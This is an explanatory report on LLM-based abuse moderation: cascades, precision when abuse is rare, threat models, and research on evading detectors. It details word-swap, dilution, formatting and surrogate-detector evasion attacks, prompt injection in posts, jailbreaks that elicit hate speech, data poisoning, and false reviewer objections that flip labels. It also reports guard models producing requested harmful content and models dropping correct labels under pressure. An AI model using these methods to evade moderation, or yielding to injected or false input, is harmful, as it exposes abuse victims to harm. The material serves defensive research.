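# Generative AI for abuse detection and victim support: attacks, misuse and safeguards

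## How generative AI detects abuse and where it can be attacked

Online abuse detection means finding messages, images and behaviour that harm other people, such as hate speech, harassment, scams, the grooming of children, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Platforms do this to enforce their rules, while charities and police investigators do it to find victims and offenders. All of them now use generative AI for part of this work, chiefly large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to read instructions and write answers. An LLM that judges whether users' content breaks a platform's rules is called a moderator model. Some organisations also use LLMs to advise people suffering abuse.

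Many people have a motive to defeat or misuse such systems. A scammer wants his messages to get through. A stalker may want the platform to suspend the woman who reported him. A government that takes over a hate-speech filter may want to use it on its critics. Their options depend on how the system works and which parts they can access.

### From word lists to written policies

The oldest tool is the keyword list, which software uses to flag any post containing a listed word. Lists are cheap, but they flag a victim's complaint that quotes a slur as well as the abuse itself. For pictures, platforms use hash matching. Software computes a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when an image is slightly altered, and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. This method finds only copies of known images, and attackers can sometimes avoid a match or cause a false one.

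A fixed classifier is a small model that learns to reproduce the labels people have given to thousands of harmful and harmless posts. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Google staff, describes how such classifiers caught explicit slurs but missed sarcasm, coded phrases and harassment that depends on context. This is partly because of how they are trained. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers the policy from what the harmful examples have in common, so when the policy changes, somebody has to label new examples and train the model again.

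An LLM can take a platform's content policy as input along with each post it assesses, so the platform can add a rule by writing a new paragraph in the policy. This matters because policies have become long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and more than 26,000 in Meta's.

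They also tested the approach on 4,000 Bluesky posts that they had labelled themselves. In a random sample of 1,000, Bluesky's own moderation had caught 12% of the posts that the researchers judged unsafe, while Google's Gemini 3.5, with the full policy in its instructions, caught 67%. Models that received only the names and short definitions of the forbidden categories flagged far too many posts, and adding the enforcement rules and exceptions roughly halved the number flagged. However, the comparison rests on few cases, since only 2.7% of the random posts were unsafe, and none of the labellers was a professional moderator.

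OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone may download, read and apply whatever policy a developer supplies, but OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model judged each text under several policies at once and got all of them right in 46.3% of cases, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode.

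A guard model is a smaller model that checks what goes into or comes out of another AI system, for instance whether somebody is asking a chatbot for bomb instructions. Meta's Llama Guard family is a prominent example. Guard models and moderator models aren't interchangeable, though both classify content as safe or unsafe. Majumdar and colleagues gave Llama Guard a thousand posts from verified news organisations, universities and similar accounts, none of which they had found unsafe. It flagged 15% of them under its own categories of harm and still flagged over 4% with Bluesky's policy in its instructions. The general-purpose model that Meta built it from flagged 2%. Conversely, Kath and colleagues report that classifiers trained on social-media comments do poorly on the manipulative prompts that people write to chatbots. So a successful attack on a guard model is only weak evidence about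 moderator models, unless it exploits something that both share.

### Labelling and detection

Kath and colleagues describe an abuse detection lifecycle with four stages: labelling, detection, review and appeals, and auditing. An invented case illustrates each stage. A woman posts a photograph of her new kitchen, and a stranger replies, "Love the blue door. See you Thursday." The photograph shows no door, and she reports the reply as a threat.

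A classifier needs labelled examples of veiled threats before it can recognise one, and human labelling is slow and expensive. Human labels are also inconsistent for abuse this subtle; Kath and colleagues cite a study in which annotators agreed only moderately about implicitly toxic statements. An LLM can do much of this work. Given raw posts, a definition of the category and perhaps a few labelled examples, it can produce labels, written reasons for them, or synthetic posts that imitate a new kind of abuse. In one project the survey describes, three LLMs voted on each item and produced 48,330 labels for media bias. Classifiers trained on those labels did about as well as those trained on expert labels, although machine labels carry the biases of the models that produce them.

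Anyone who can add material to the collection can tamper with this stage, including users whose posts and reports feed it, contractors who check it and firms that sell data. Data poisoning means planting false examples, labels or reports in the data a system learns from. The survey cites work in which changing 1% of the training examples could plant a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes the model misbehave whenever it appears.

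Detection begins when a user sends a message. A platform could have an LLM check every message, but few could afford to. An LLM generates its answer one word fragment at a time, which is slow, and Kath and colleagues put its cost per decision orders of magnitude above that of a small classifier. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4, an open Google model, processed about 49 posts a minute with the full Bluesky policy. At that rate, a platform with a billion posts a day would need some 14,000 copies of their set-up running around the clock, mostly to check harmless posts.

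Platforms therefore build cascades, in which a model that needs little computing screens everything and passes on only the risky or doubtful part. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that TikTok put into production. A router compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk videos and filters out the 97.5% of traffic that resembles none of them. An LLM that processes both images and text then classifies the rest, giving a yes or no and a probability. The cascade needed 1.5% of the computing required to run the LLM on every video. In live trials on twelve kinds of violation, the platform acted against 41% more content than before, and a larger share of its actions were correct.

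How many cases to pass to a larger model depends on the budget. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a cascade of guard models that sent between 35% and 43% of cases to a model with eight billion parameters at a looser setting. At a stricter setting, it sent about 60%, and test scores rose by roughly four to five points. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for its own products. Small classifiers that rarely miss relevant text flag topics such as biology or self-harm, and a reasoning model reviews what they flag.

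A cascade also gives attackers an easier target. Whatever the router drops never reaches the LLM, however capable the LLM is, so they only have to make the router classify a violation as ordinary. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their router can miss violations. They could not count those misses in their offline test because they drew the test videos from the router's output.

The blue-door reply would probably pass such a filter, since it resembles many compliments. On many platforms, a moderator model would see it only if the woman reported it. The model would then receive context along with the reply. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a template that combines the task instruction, the policy and the content with the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. This context can decide the case, because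 the reply looks less like a compliment if the stranger's last thirty posts are all about the same woman. The model estimates the probability that the reply breaks the rule, and the platform acts if that probability passes a threshold.

Nearly all of that material, including the biography, comes from the stranger, so he is best placed to tamper with it. He can try evasion, which means changing harmful content so that the detector misses it but people still understand it. He can also address the model directly.

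### Why a post can act as an instruction

Prompt injection occurs when the model treats text in the material under review as an instruction. It arises because templates like the one above pass the instruction, the policy and the user's content to the model as one stream.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the cause by comparing LLMs with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never executes what a visitor types. An LLM has no such separation. It predicts the next token, or word fragment, from a sequence that contains both the platform's rules and the stranger's reply. David C gives the example of a job applicant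 who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. On a social network, an attacker can simply put the instruction in a post.

Developers can mark where untrusted content begins, train models to prioritize the platform's instructions, or screen for suspicious phrases. David C thinks these measures can make attacks harder but doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the weakness. He calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that people can trick into using powers they lack themselves. He mainly advises limiting what the LLM is allowed to do, through controls that don't depend on the LLM itself. A successful injection against a moderator model that can only return a verdict on one post yields one wrong verdict. If the model can also suspend accounts, close reports or open private messages, the post's author may gain some control over those powers.

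Training a model for moderation does not by itself protect it from manipulation. OpenAI ran a test in which a user's message tries to make the model print a phrase that higher-ranking instructions forbid. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model passed 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the general model it was built from. The smaller safeguard model passed 51% of the time, compared with 64% for its general model. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, for which it does not recommend the safeguard models, so the results indicate a risk but do not measure how often a hostile post would change a moderation decision.

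Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that the company behind the model sets instructions that rank above those of its customers. A platform may therefore believe its policy sets hard rules when other instructions, whose contents it may not know, can override them.

### Review, appeals and audits

Suppose the moderator model gives the blue-door reply a middling score. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for such doubt. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, a senior reviewer should look at the case. If the policy has a gap, the people who write it should be told. Both reasons could apply here, because the model has no information on whether the two people have met, and the policy may not mention threats made by showing knowledge of where someone lives.

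At the review stage, an LLM receives the reply, the thread around it, the woman's report and the policy. It summarizes the case for the human reviewer and drafts an explanation for the users. If the platform removes the reply and the stranger appeals, the LLM also receives his claim that they are old friends and that she invited him. Both people have an interest in the outcome. A false report or a dishonest appeal can slant the summary, and a biased reviewer can approve the slanted summary.

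Reviewers also have reason to be wary of a model's explanations. Kath and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave plausible reasons that had little to do with what had determined the verdict, and others in which fluent prose led moderators to accept wrong explanations more often. Even a faithful explanation may rest on a narrow reading of the rules. Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their verdicts, and each model never cited about half of the 177 rules. Where one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the two researchers who examined the disagreements agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time, so such cases may have no settled answer to check the models against.

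Auditing looks at many cases together. An LLM may search logs of past decisions for errors that affect one group more than another. It may also write hostile test posts for red teaming, the authorised attempt to make a system fail so that its owner can repair it. Months later, an audit might find the blue-door reply among the threats that the first filter let through, if someone sampled the posts it had passed. The people who choose the sample and keep the logs can distort the result. The company that supplies the model can also distort it unintentionally. Kath and colleagues note that firms often update their models unannounced, and a test that worked before an update may fail afterwards. The audit's findings go back into the labelled data, so a corrupt verdict can become a training example.

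### Four attackers

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Calling a detector "robust" means little without one, because attackers have very different levels of access to these systems.

An attacker with an ordinary user account can write posts and usually wants a false negative, meaning harmful content that the system passes as harmless. They see only the system's decisions, which makes this a black-box attack, but they can try again with different words or another account. They may know more than the platform assumes, because policies are public and anyone can download models such as Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard to practise on. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, and a defence that has faced only naive attempts has not been tested much.

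Malicious reporters tend to want a false positive, in which the system flags something harmless. An abusive former partner can report his victim's posts, alone or with friends, and hope that the number of complaints counts as evidence, all without posting anything prohibited himself. A malicious reviewer, whether a contractor or a volunteer moderator, is better placed to manipulate the system because he sees the queue and the model's explanations, and his decisions may become training labels for the next model.

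The insider works for the platform or its suppliers and can change the system's policy text, threshold, bank of known violations and logs. LLMs have made this easier. Neumann and colleagues observe that a platform can now reconfigure its moderation by editing one sentence, where it once had to retrain a model. The edit need not look hostile, because even minor changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions about the same content, according to *Case as Judge* (2026). In that paper's own system, past cases vote on new ones, so an insider could get the same effect by relabelling a few old cases. A reworded policy is also harder to notice than retraining, which involves a new dataset and several colleagues, because it leaves only an entry in the version history, if the platform keeps one.

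The operator owns or controls the system, and can change its purpose without having to break any part of it. OpenAI advertises that its models apply any policy a developer writes, and gives the harmless examples of cheating in video games and fake product reviews. A policy that describes criticism of a minister would technically work just as well. The system then works as its owner intends, and low error rates make matters worse for the people it finds. Technical defences against the user, the reporter and the insider do not stop the operator, so any protection has to come from outside, through law, contracts or independent oversight.

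### Error rates when abuse is rare

A detector makes mistakes even when nobody attacks it, and their number depends heavily on how rare abuse is. Recall is the share of abusive messages that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are abusive. Before punishing someone over a flag, a platform needs to know the precision, but test results often omit it or report it for a mix of messages unlike the platform's own.

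A hypothetical platform has a billion messages, of which 1 in 10,000 is abusive. Its detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless | 4,999,500 | 994,900,500 | 999,900,000 |
| All messages | 5,094,500 | 994,905,500 | 1,000,000,000 |

The detector produces 95,000 correct flags and about 5 million wrong ones. Precision is 95,000 divided by 5,094,500, or 1.9%. In general, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and a share *p* of abusive messages:

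precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, harmless messages so outnumber abusive ones that false flags can outnumber correct ones even at a low false positive rate. For at least half of its flags to be correct, this platform would need a false positive rate below 1 in 10,000.

The invented false positive rate of 0.5% may be too low. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) tested LLM moderation on 1,500 examples, of which 934 were risky. In the set-up with the highest recall, the model caught 98.8% of the risky examples and flagged 7.1% of the harmless ones, which gives a precision of about 96%. On the invented platform, where harmless messages are far more common, the same two rates would give 71 million wrong flags and a precision of 0.14%. Real precision would probably be higher, because the harmless examples in a test set can be trickier than everyday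 chat. A model's false positive rate also varies with the content it checks. In the tests by Majumdar and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 with the full policy flagged none of the thousand posts from verified organisations, but its results on random posts imply that it wrongly flagged between 1% and 2% of the harmless ones.

Their results on real posts also show that precision falls when unsafe posts are rarer. Gemini's precision was 0.88 among posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 84% of which the researchers judged unsafe, but 0.55 among random posts. The precision of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 fell from 0.87 to 0.31.

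If the invented platform automatically suspended the sender of every flagged message, it would punish about 53 innocent people for each abuser (assuming one flag per person). A flag this weak can justify a second look, but not a ban or a report to the police. Having people review every flagged message would also be difficult. If the billion messages are one day's traffic and a reviewer checks 500 a day, the platform would need about 10,000 reviewers.

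It could raise the threshold and flag only what is nearly certain, but it would then miss more abuse. Bluesky's deployed system showed this pattern in the random sample, with no wrong flags and a recall of 12%. Or it could run a second check on the flagged messages. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, precision would rise from 1.9% to about 78%. But two models that learned from similar text may well be misled by the same messages, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Neumann and colleagues would keep LLMs out of the final decision for different reasons. A model cannot take responsibility for a decision, and people need someone they can appeal to.

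Users' reports help because they raise the share of abusive messages among those the detector checks. If 1 reported message in 10 is abusive, the same detector reaches a precision of about 95%. But that figure depends on honest reporting. If a hostile crowd reports so many harmless messages that only 1 reported message in 1,000 is abusive, precision drops to 16%, even though the model hasn't changed.

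## Experiments with disguised abusive content

The error rates so far apply when nobody is trying to fool the detector. To test evasion, researchers alter abusive text that a detector catches and submit it again. They report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the wrong decision the attacker wanted, in this case a false negative. Evasion also requires that people still understand the abuse, and some published success rates fall considerably when this is taken into account.

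### Hate speech that machines write and disguise

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on LLM-written hate speech in *HATEBENCH*. They asked six models, from GPT-4 to small open ones such as Vicuna, for statements about 34 identity groups. Half of the requests were for kind or neutral statements and half for negative ones. Because most LLMs refuse to write hate speech, they also sent every request with two jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety rules. Three of the researchers then labelled the results by hand. Discarding the refusals left 7,838 texts, of which 3,641 were hateful.

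The researchers ran the texts through eight detectors, including Google's Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and TweetHate, an open classifier trained on tweets. All eight score texts for hatefulness without taking a platform's policy as input, so they are closer to fixed classifiers than to moderator models. When the hateful texts were not disguised, OpenAI's detector caught 90% of them, Perspective 87% and TweetHate 81%.

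Most of the detectors did much worse on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's, but many of the extra errors were false positives. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, even when praising people, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Perspective classified only 46% of GPT-4's harmless texts correctly. Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors lose effectiveness as LLMs improve. The false positives are a fault in the detector, but they don't show that newer models write hate speech that is harder to catch.

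For the first of two simulated hate campaigns, the researchers picked 120 hateful texts that Perspective, OpenAI's detector and TweetHate had all flagged. The simulated attacker could see each detector's classification and score but not how it worked. Four attack programs found the words that most affected the score and replaced them with misspellings or near-synonyms until the detector stopped flagging the text. A fifth used an LLM to paraphrase the whole text. The most successful, a word-swapping program called TextFooler, got 96.6% of the texts past Perspective, 97.4% past OpenAI's detector and 97.5% past TweetHate. The program that relied on misspellings got between 73% and 78% past the detectors.

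The attacks work because the detectors rely heavily on a few words. Shen and colleagues found that the words with the most influence on the scores were names of groups, such as "gay", "lesbian" and "whites", and put-downs such as "inferior". Replacing one of these lowers the score sharply. But the name of the group is also part of what makes the text hate speech, so a detector may be right to pass a text that no longer names anybody.

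Three of the researchers reread a sample of the altered texts. They found that 73% of the texts TextFooler had altered to get past Perspective were still as hateful as the originals, compared with only 35% to 44% of the paraphrases, depending on the detector. The paraphrasing attack got 94% of its texts past OpenAI's detector, but in many of those cases the LLM had probably removed the hate and the detector was right not to flag them.

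Shen and colleagues then prevented TextFooler from changing the names of groups. Its success rate fell to 85.2% against Perspective but stayed above 95% against the other two detectors, and at least 95% of the altered texts remained hateful. If the reread sample is typical, between 81% and 95% of these attempts produced hateful text that the detector missed. This range is a fairer estimate of the attack's success than the headline figure of 97%.

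### Practising on a copy

TextFooler needed 207 to 329 queries per text on average. On a social network, each query would be a post, and someone who posts 300 versions of the same insult is likely to hit a posting limit or be suspended. The second campaign avoids this with a surrogate detector. The attacker sends the target detector a large batch of texts, records its decisions and trains a small model to reproduce them. They can then test as many versions as they like on this copy and send the target only the finished text.

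The copies were trained on about 5,800 texts and agreed with their target detectors on 93% to 96% of the texts kept aside for testing. Nearly all the disguised texts optimised against a copy fooled that copy, but only 21% to 51% of them also fooled the real detector. Two detectors can agree on almost every ordinary text and still have different weak spots, because ordinary texts seldom expose them.

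Shen and colleagues report that the copy makes the attack 13 to 21 times faster against the two commercial detectors. This figure compares the time spent per text and excludes the queries needed to build the copy. When those are included, copying Perspective takes fewer queries than attacking it directly once the attacker wants more than about 17 successful texts. The copy is therefore not worth building for one abusive message, but it saves queries in a campaign of thousands, even if half or more of the messages fail. A rough copy may be enough. One trained on only 100 texts got 23% of attempts past TweetHate, compared with 50% for one trained on the full set.

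The attacker needs a detector that scores any text submitted to it. Perspective and OpenAI's service do this for anyone with an account. A platform's in-house detector normally scores only actual posts, and the person posting doesn't see the score.

### A replication with newer models

Published attacks on detectors can stop working when companies update their models. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the whole experiment. On the original 120 texts, the success rates were almost the same as before, and most of those for Perspective and TweetHate changed by no more than one percentage point.

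They also found a flaw in how Shen and colleagues had chosen those texts. For OpenAI's detector, the original team had used a low cut-off to decide that a text was "caught" and a higher one to decide that it had later "evaded" detection. As a result, 6 of the 120 texts counted as successful evasions before anyone had altered them. Becker and colleagues drew 120 fresh texts from the same collection, using one cut-off throughout, and the average success rate fell by 6.2 percentage points. These are the results for Perspective:

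| Attack on Perspective | Success, original texts | Success, fresh texts | Still hateful, original check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspelling | 78.2% | 71.7% | 76.0% |
| Misspelling and word swaps | 84.9% | 76.7% | 84.6% |
| Word swaps from a dictionary of synonyms | 93.3% | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| TextFooler | 96.6% | 88.3% | 73.3% |
| TextFooler, sparing the names of groups | 85.2% | 76.7% | 95.4% |
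| Paraphrase by an LLM | 82.4% | 79.8% | 34.8% |

Becker and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the flawed selection. However, the inconsistent cut-off concerned OpenAI's detector, and Perspective's rates fell too. With only 120 texts in each sample, chance probably explains part of the drop. The ranking of the attacks hardly changed, so the conclusion that word swaps are more effective than misspellings is more reliable than any single percentage.

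The replication also gives a better idea of how long an attack takes. Shen and colleagues needed 38 seconds to get one text past Perspective with TextFooler, which means they sent more than eight queries a second. At the one query per second that an ordinary free account allows, the same attack took Becker and colleagues over five minutes per text.

OpenAI has since replaced the moderation model used in the original test. Most attacks on the original texts succeeded less often against the September 2024 version of its successor, by about five percentage points on average. The restricted TextFooler's success rate fell the most, from 95.5% to 82.5%, and since its texts nearly always stay hateful, this looks like a real improvement. The unrestricted version's rate rose slightly to 99.1%, but partly because it replaced the names of groups, so the new detector may have been right to pass some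 of those texts. Misspelling, the weakest attack, still succeeded 71% of the time.

The larger change was in the LLMs that write the hate speech. With the same requests and two jailbreaks, GPT-4 now produced no hateful texts, and neither did two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b. GPT-3.5 produced 455, down from 1,079. But Mistral-7B-Instruct, which anyone can download, produced 1,253 in 1,836 attempts, more than any other model. The zeros show that two old jailbreaks no longer work on those three OpenAI models, but attackers can use other models, and Vicuna is still as easy to obtain as it was in 2023.

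Becker and colleagues used TextFooler to disguise texts from this new collection, and 92% to 98% of them got past the three detectors. These figures are less reliable than the earlier ones because an LLM, GPT-5-mini, labelled the texts as hateful or not. Its labels matched human labels 86% to 88% of the time, and its most common error was labelling harmless texts as hateful. Some of the texts counted as evasions may therefore have been harmless from the start.

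Dependence on particular words also hurts innocent users. With the cut-offs that Becker and colleagues chose, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, many of which simply contained the word "gay". Several detectors flagged one of these harmless texts, which said that gay people are awesome. The problem disappeared with the original cut-offs, so it isn't inherent to these detectors, but a platform risks it by lowering the cut-off to catch more disguised abuse.

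### Text that people can read and moderators miss

In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) kept the abusive words but changed how they look on the screen, whereas the attacks above mostly change the words themselves.

Readers use size, spacing and emphasis to decide what to read first and which words belong together. A moderation model has little access to these cues because it receives text as a sequence of tokens. Some formatting is lost in the conversion, and some becomes unusual characters that are rare in the model's training data. Formatting can therefore make a short threat inside a cheerful hotel review stand out to a reader, while the model receives what is mostly a hotel review.

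Experiments with disguised abuse need human readers as well as detectors. Yang and colleagues devised 108 ways of formatting a hidden message and recruited 370 people online to find out which formats people could read. In the first round, 120 people compared pairs of texts that contained the same message in different formats and chose the text where the message was easier to recognise. The researchers kept the 21 best formats. In the second round, 250 people each read 21 texts on a phone, said whether they saw anything harmful and typed out the words they had found.

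Asking people to type the words was useful because their own reports of what they had recognised were unreliable. Some said they had recognised the full message but typed only the rudest word, and others said they had seen only part of it but typed all of it. After the researchers checked the answers by hand, the average recognition rate dropped from 83% to 80%. They kept the ten formats in which at least 80% of readers had recognised the message.

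Yang and colleagues then attacked thirteen moderation systems, including Perspective, OpenAI's newer moderation model, Llama Guard 3, GPT-4o and two of Google's Gemini models. The attacker could try up to three formats and succeeded if any of them passed. Under this rule, the systems detected fewer than 1% of the messages. At least 86% of readers had recognised these formats in the second round, but Yang and colleagues did not show every attack text to human readers.

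An ordinary user would prefer to succeed at the first attempt, since each failure may draw attention to the account. Yang and colleagues report single-attempt results for ten of the systems, using the format that 92% of readers had recognised. Llama Guard 3 had caught between 75% and 98% of the plain messages, depending on the type of harm, but caught none of the disguised ones. GPT-4o had caught at least 89% of the plain messages but caught less than 5% of the disguised ones. Microsoft's Azure service did best on the disguised messages, catching only 12% to 17%.

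Yang and colleagues also tested four small open classifiers built on older technology, which had caught 60% to 69% of the plain messages. After three attempts, they still caught 12% to 16% of the disguised ones, more than the much larger models on the main list. The test did not include the current flagship models, so it doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed since GPT-4o.

Mixing the abusive words into harmless text, with no special formatting, got about 70% of messages past Perspective. Adding formatting raised this to 99%. So a large share of the evasion comes from dilution, which works on any detector that scores a post as a whole. The formatting also helps the reader find the abusive message in the surrounding text. Perspective missed between 6% and 38% of the plain messages, depending on the type of harm, so the disguise doesn't account for all of the 70%.

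The survey also gave readers an advantage by telling them to look for harmful language. To check whether this made people see abuse where there was none, the researchers gave two other groups only harmless texts. Only about 3% of those groups' judgements were false alarms, so the recognition rates are not just the result of guessing. However, the rates describe attentive readers, and someone casually scrolling through reviews would probably notice less.

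Yang and colleagues also ran the older attacks on the same thirteen systems, and the results are hard to reconcile with those of Shen and colleagues. A version of TextFooler got only 33% of messages past Perspective, compared with 97% in the earlier test. Its success rate against the other systems ranged from 8% to 63%. One likely reason for the difference between the two tests is that the earlier texts averaged 66 words, while these messages had at most ten, which leaves few words to swap. The two teams also used different versions of the attack. A success rate for TextFooler therefore means little without details of the texts, the version and the number of attempts.

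All of these tests used the companies' public interfaces, and none ran on a live platform. A platform could strip the formatting before publishing a post, which would also remove the cue for readers, but Yang and colleagues report that some of their formats survive this. They expect retraining a model on disguised text to help more than adding instructions to its prompt.

### Guard models and unfamiliar requests

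A detector can also fail when a request is worded in an unfamiliar way, even if every word is plain. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, which were requests to chatbots rather than posts by users. Most came from public collections of jailbreaks and harmless conversations, but Young wrote 145 new ones, many of which present a harmful request as academic research or routine business. The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

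Young suspects that the models had seen the public prompts, or similar ones, during training. That is plausible, because those collections had been online for some time and developers want their models to do well on them. But by Young's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that called everything safe would therefore score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of more than 30 points without any memorisation. The new prompts may also be harder, since someone who frames a request as a security assessment may really be doing one. With only 145 new prompts, Young puts the margin of error at about 8 points either way.

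Qwen3Guard's score fell by 57 points, more than the margin of error can explain, so the model clearly struggled with the new prompts. How much of the fall comes from memorised test material is unclear. Young proposes judging guard models mainly by how small the gap is between their scores on the two sets of prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, at 6.5 points. But a model that did equally badly on both sets would have no gap, so the measure means little without the scores. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was also one of two guard models that sometimes wrote the harmful content a prompt asked for instead of classifying the prompt.

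It is doubtful how far these results apply to social media posts. The Llama Guard models in Young's test let through 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts but caught no more than 22% of the harmful ones. Yet Llama Guard flagged 15% of the harmless posts that Majumdar and colleagues gave it. The same family of models therefore missed far too many harmful chatbot prompts but flagged too many harmless posts. The doubt about public test sets does apply to posts, because developers of moderator models can train on those sets too.

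### Coded and indirect language

People who groom children for sexual abuse don't need word-swapping software to disguise their intent. They often spend weeks building trust in conversations that contain nothing sexual, and use hints and code words when they do turn to sex. In *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) trained classifiers to rate the degree of risk in offenders' chats with real victims, police officers and adult decoys posing as children. The classifiers failed to flag cases in which the offender used indirect or coded language. Those cases also contained more words missing from the models' vocabulary.

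New code words are easier to handle than indirect speech, because a platform that learns of one can add it to a policy or a training set. "Is your mum home?" is an ordinary question from a neighbour but a worrying one from an adult stranger who has been chatting to a child every night for a month. A classifier that sees only one message or a short extract lacks the information to tell these cases apart, just as the blue-door reply could not be interpreted without the photograph and the stranger's other posts.

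Hate speech can be disguised in a similar way. Becker and colleagues cite another benchmark, SoftHateBench, in which many systems that catch open hatred missed the same hostility when it was written as a reasoned argument that appeared to break no rule. A platform may not want to remove such text. Grooming is clearly harmful, but a moderator can often see the harm only by reading the whole conversation.

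### From the laboratory to a platform

The success rates in these experiments measure how often disguised abuse gets past a detector. They don't measure how many of a platform's users disguise their abuse, and the number of missed messages depends heavily on that. The invented platform in the previous section had 100,000 abusive messages and a detector that caught 95% of them. Suppose disguised messages get through 90% of the time. If 1 abusive message in 100 is disguised, the detector misses 5,850 messages instead of 5,000, and the platform might never notice. If half are disguised, it misses 47,500.

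Most people who send abuse act in anger without trying to hide it, which would support the lower figure. Organised groups, however, can share one working method among thousands of accounts, and the surrogate detector is more useful to them than to a lone abuser. Only data from live platforms can show how common disguised abuse is. Audits of how Roblox users get around its chat filter are one example, though auditors find only the disguises they recognise.

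Each experiment also tests only the first decision, whereas a platform may run further checks. Most of the attacks on hate-speech detectors needed over a hundred near-identical queries per text, and Shen and colleagues suggest that detectors' owners watch for this pattern. A platform might also notice a group of new accounts behaving alike, whatever their posts contain.

People who receive disguised abuse may report it even if a model has missed it. The disguise has to leave the abuse readable, so if 86% of readers can recognise a message as abuse, most of its victims can report it. A woman who is sent a threat can alert the platform, though only after she has read it. The platform gets no such report when the readers welcome the content, as in a group that shares hate speech among its own members, or when the reader is a child who doesn't yet see anything wrong. If a report goes back to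 the model that missed the abuse the first time, the model may well miss it again.

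## Experiments that corrupt the instructions, feedback and data behind a decision

A moderator model's verdict on a post also depends on the platform's policy, a reviewer's comments and the labels in the training data. An attacker can influence the verdict by changing one of these instead of rewording the post. Prompt injection hides such a change inside the post, while other attacks reach the model separately, for instance as feedback from someone the platform trusts.

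### False feedback from a reviewer

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, tested how a model responds to false feedback from a reviewer. The model first labelled a post as hateful or normal. It then received the post again, with its first label and an objection that always argued for the wrong answer and was presented as the judgement of a trained human annotator. The model then gave a second label.

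Whitewashing means getting the model to pass hate speech as normal, for example by calling it a joke or banter within a group. Smearing means getting it to mark normal content as hateful. Suppose someone writes that their grandmother cooks as if for a whole village. An attacker could smear the post by claiming that "village" is a coded insult to immigrants. Lu and colleagues used four kinds of objection:

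- A direct objection only states that the annotator chose the opposite label.
- A boundary objection adds a rule that moves the line between hateful and normal. The rule is very broad for smearing and very narrow for whitewashing.
- A rationale objection adds a reason specific to the post, such as the supposed meaning of "village".
- A combined objection contains both the rule and the reason.

Linguists wrote the rules, and GPT-5.1 drafted the reasons. People then checked that each reason was relevant and sounded plausible. More than 97% passed, so an attacker could produce such objections in bulk.

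The posts came from two public datasets. The Social Bias Inference Corpus contains social-media posts about stereotypes, and the Implicit Hate Corpus concentrates on hatred that depends on context. Together they hold almost 64,000 posts, but the error counts in the paper imply that the team tested about 2,200 from the first and 2,500 from the second, half of them hateful. These are the results for the Social Bias posts:

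| Model | Accuracy before | After a direct objection | After the most damaging objection | Fall in points | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 80.5% | 63.4% | 20.5 | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84.8% | 64.7% | 43.7% | 41.1 | 48.5% |
| Claude 4.5 | 85.6% | 41.8% | 37.6% | 48.0 | 56.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% | 74.2% | 45.1% | 33.2 | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 52.2% | 22.3% | 53.6 | 70.7% |
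| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0% | 24.2% | 4.2% | 68.8 | 94.3% |

Five of the six models ended up below the 50% that guessing would give. A model that copied the annotator's label would score zero, and Llama came close to that. Accuracy before the attack did not predict resistance well. GPT-5.1, Gemini and Claude started within two points of each other, but a bare statement of disagreement lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by about 3 points and Claude's by 44.

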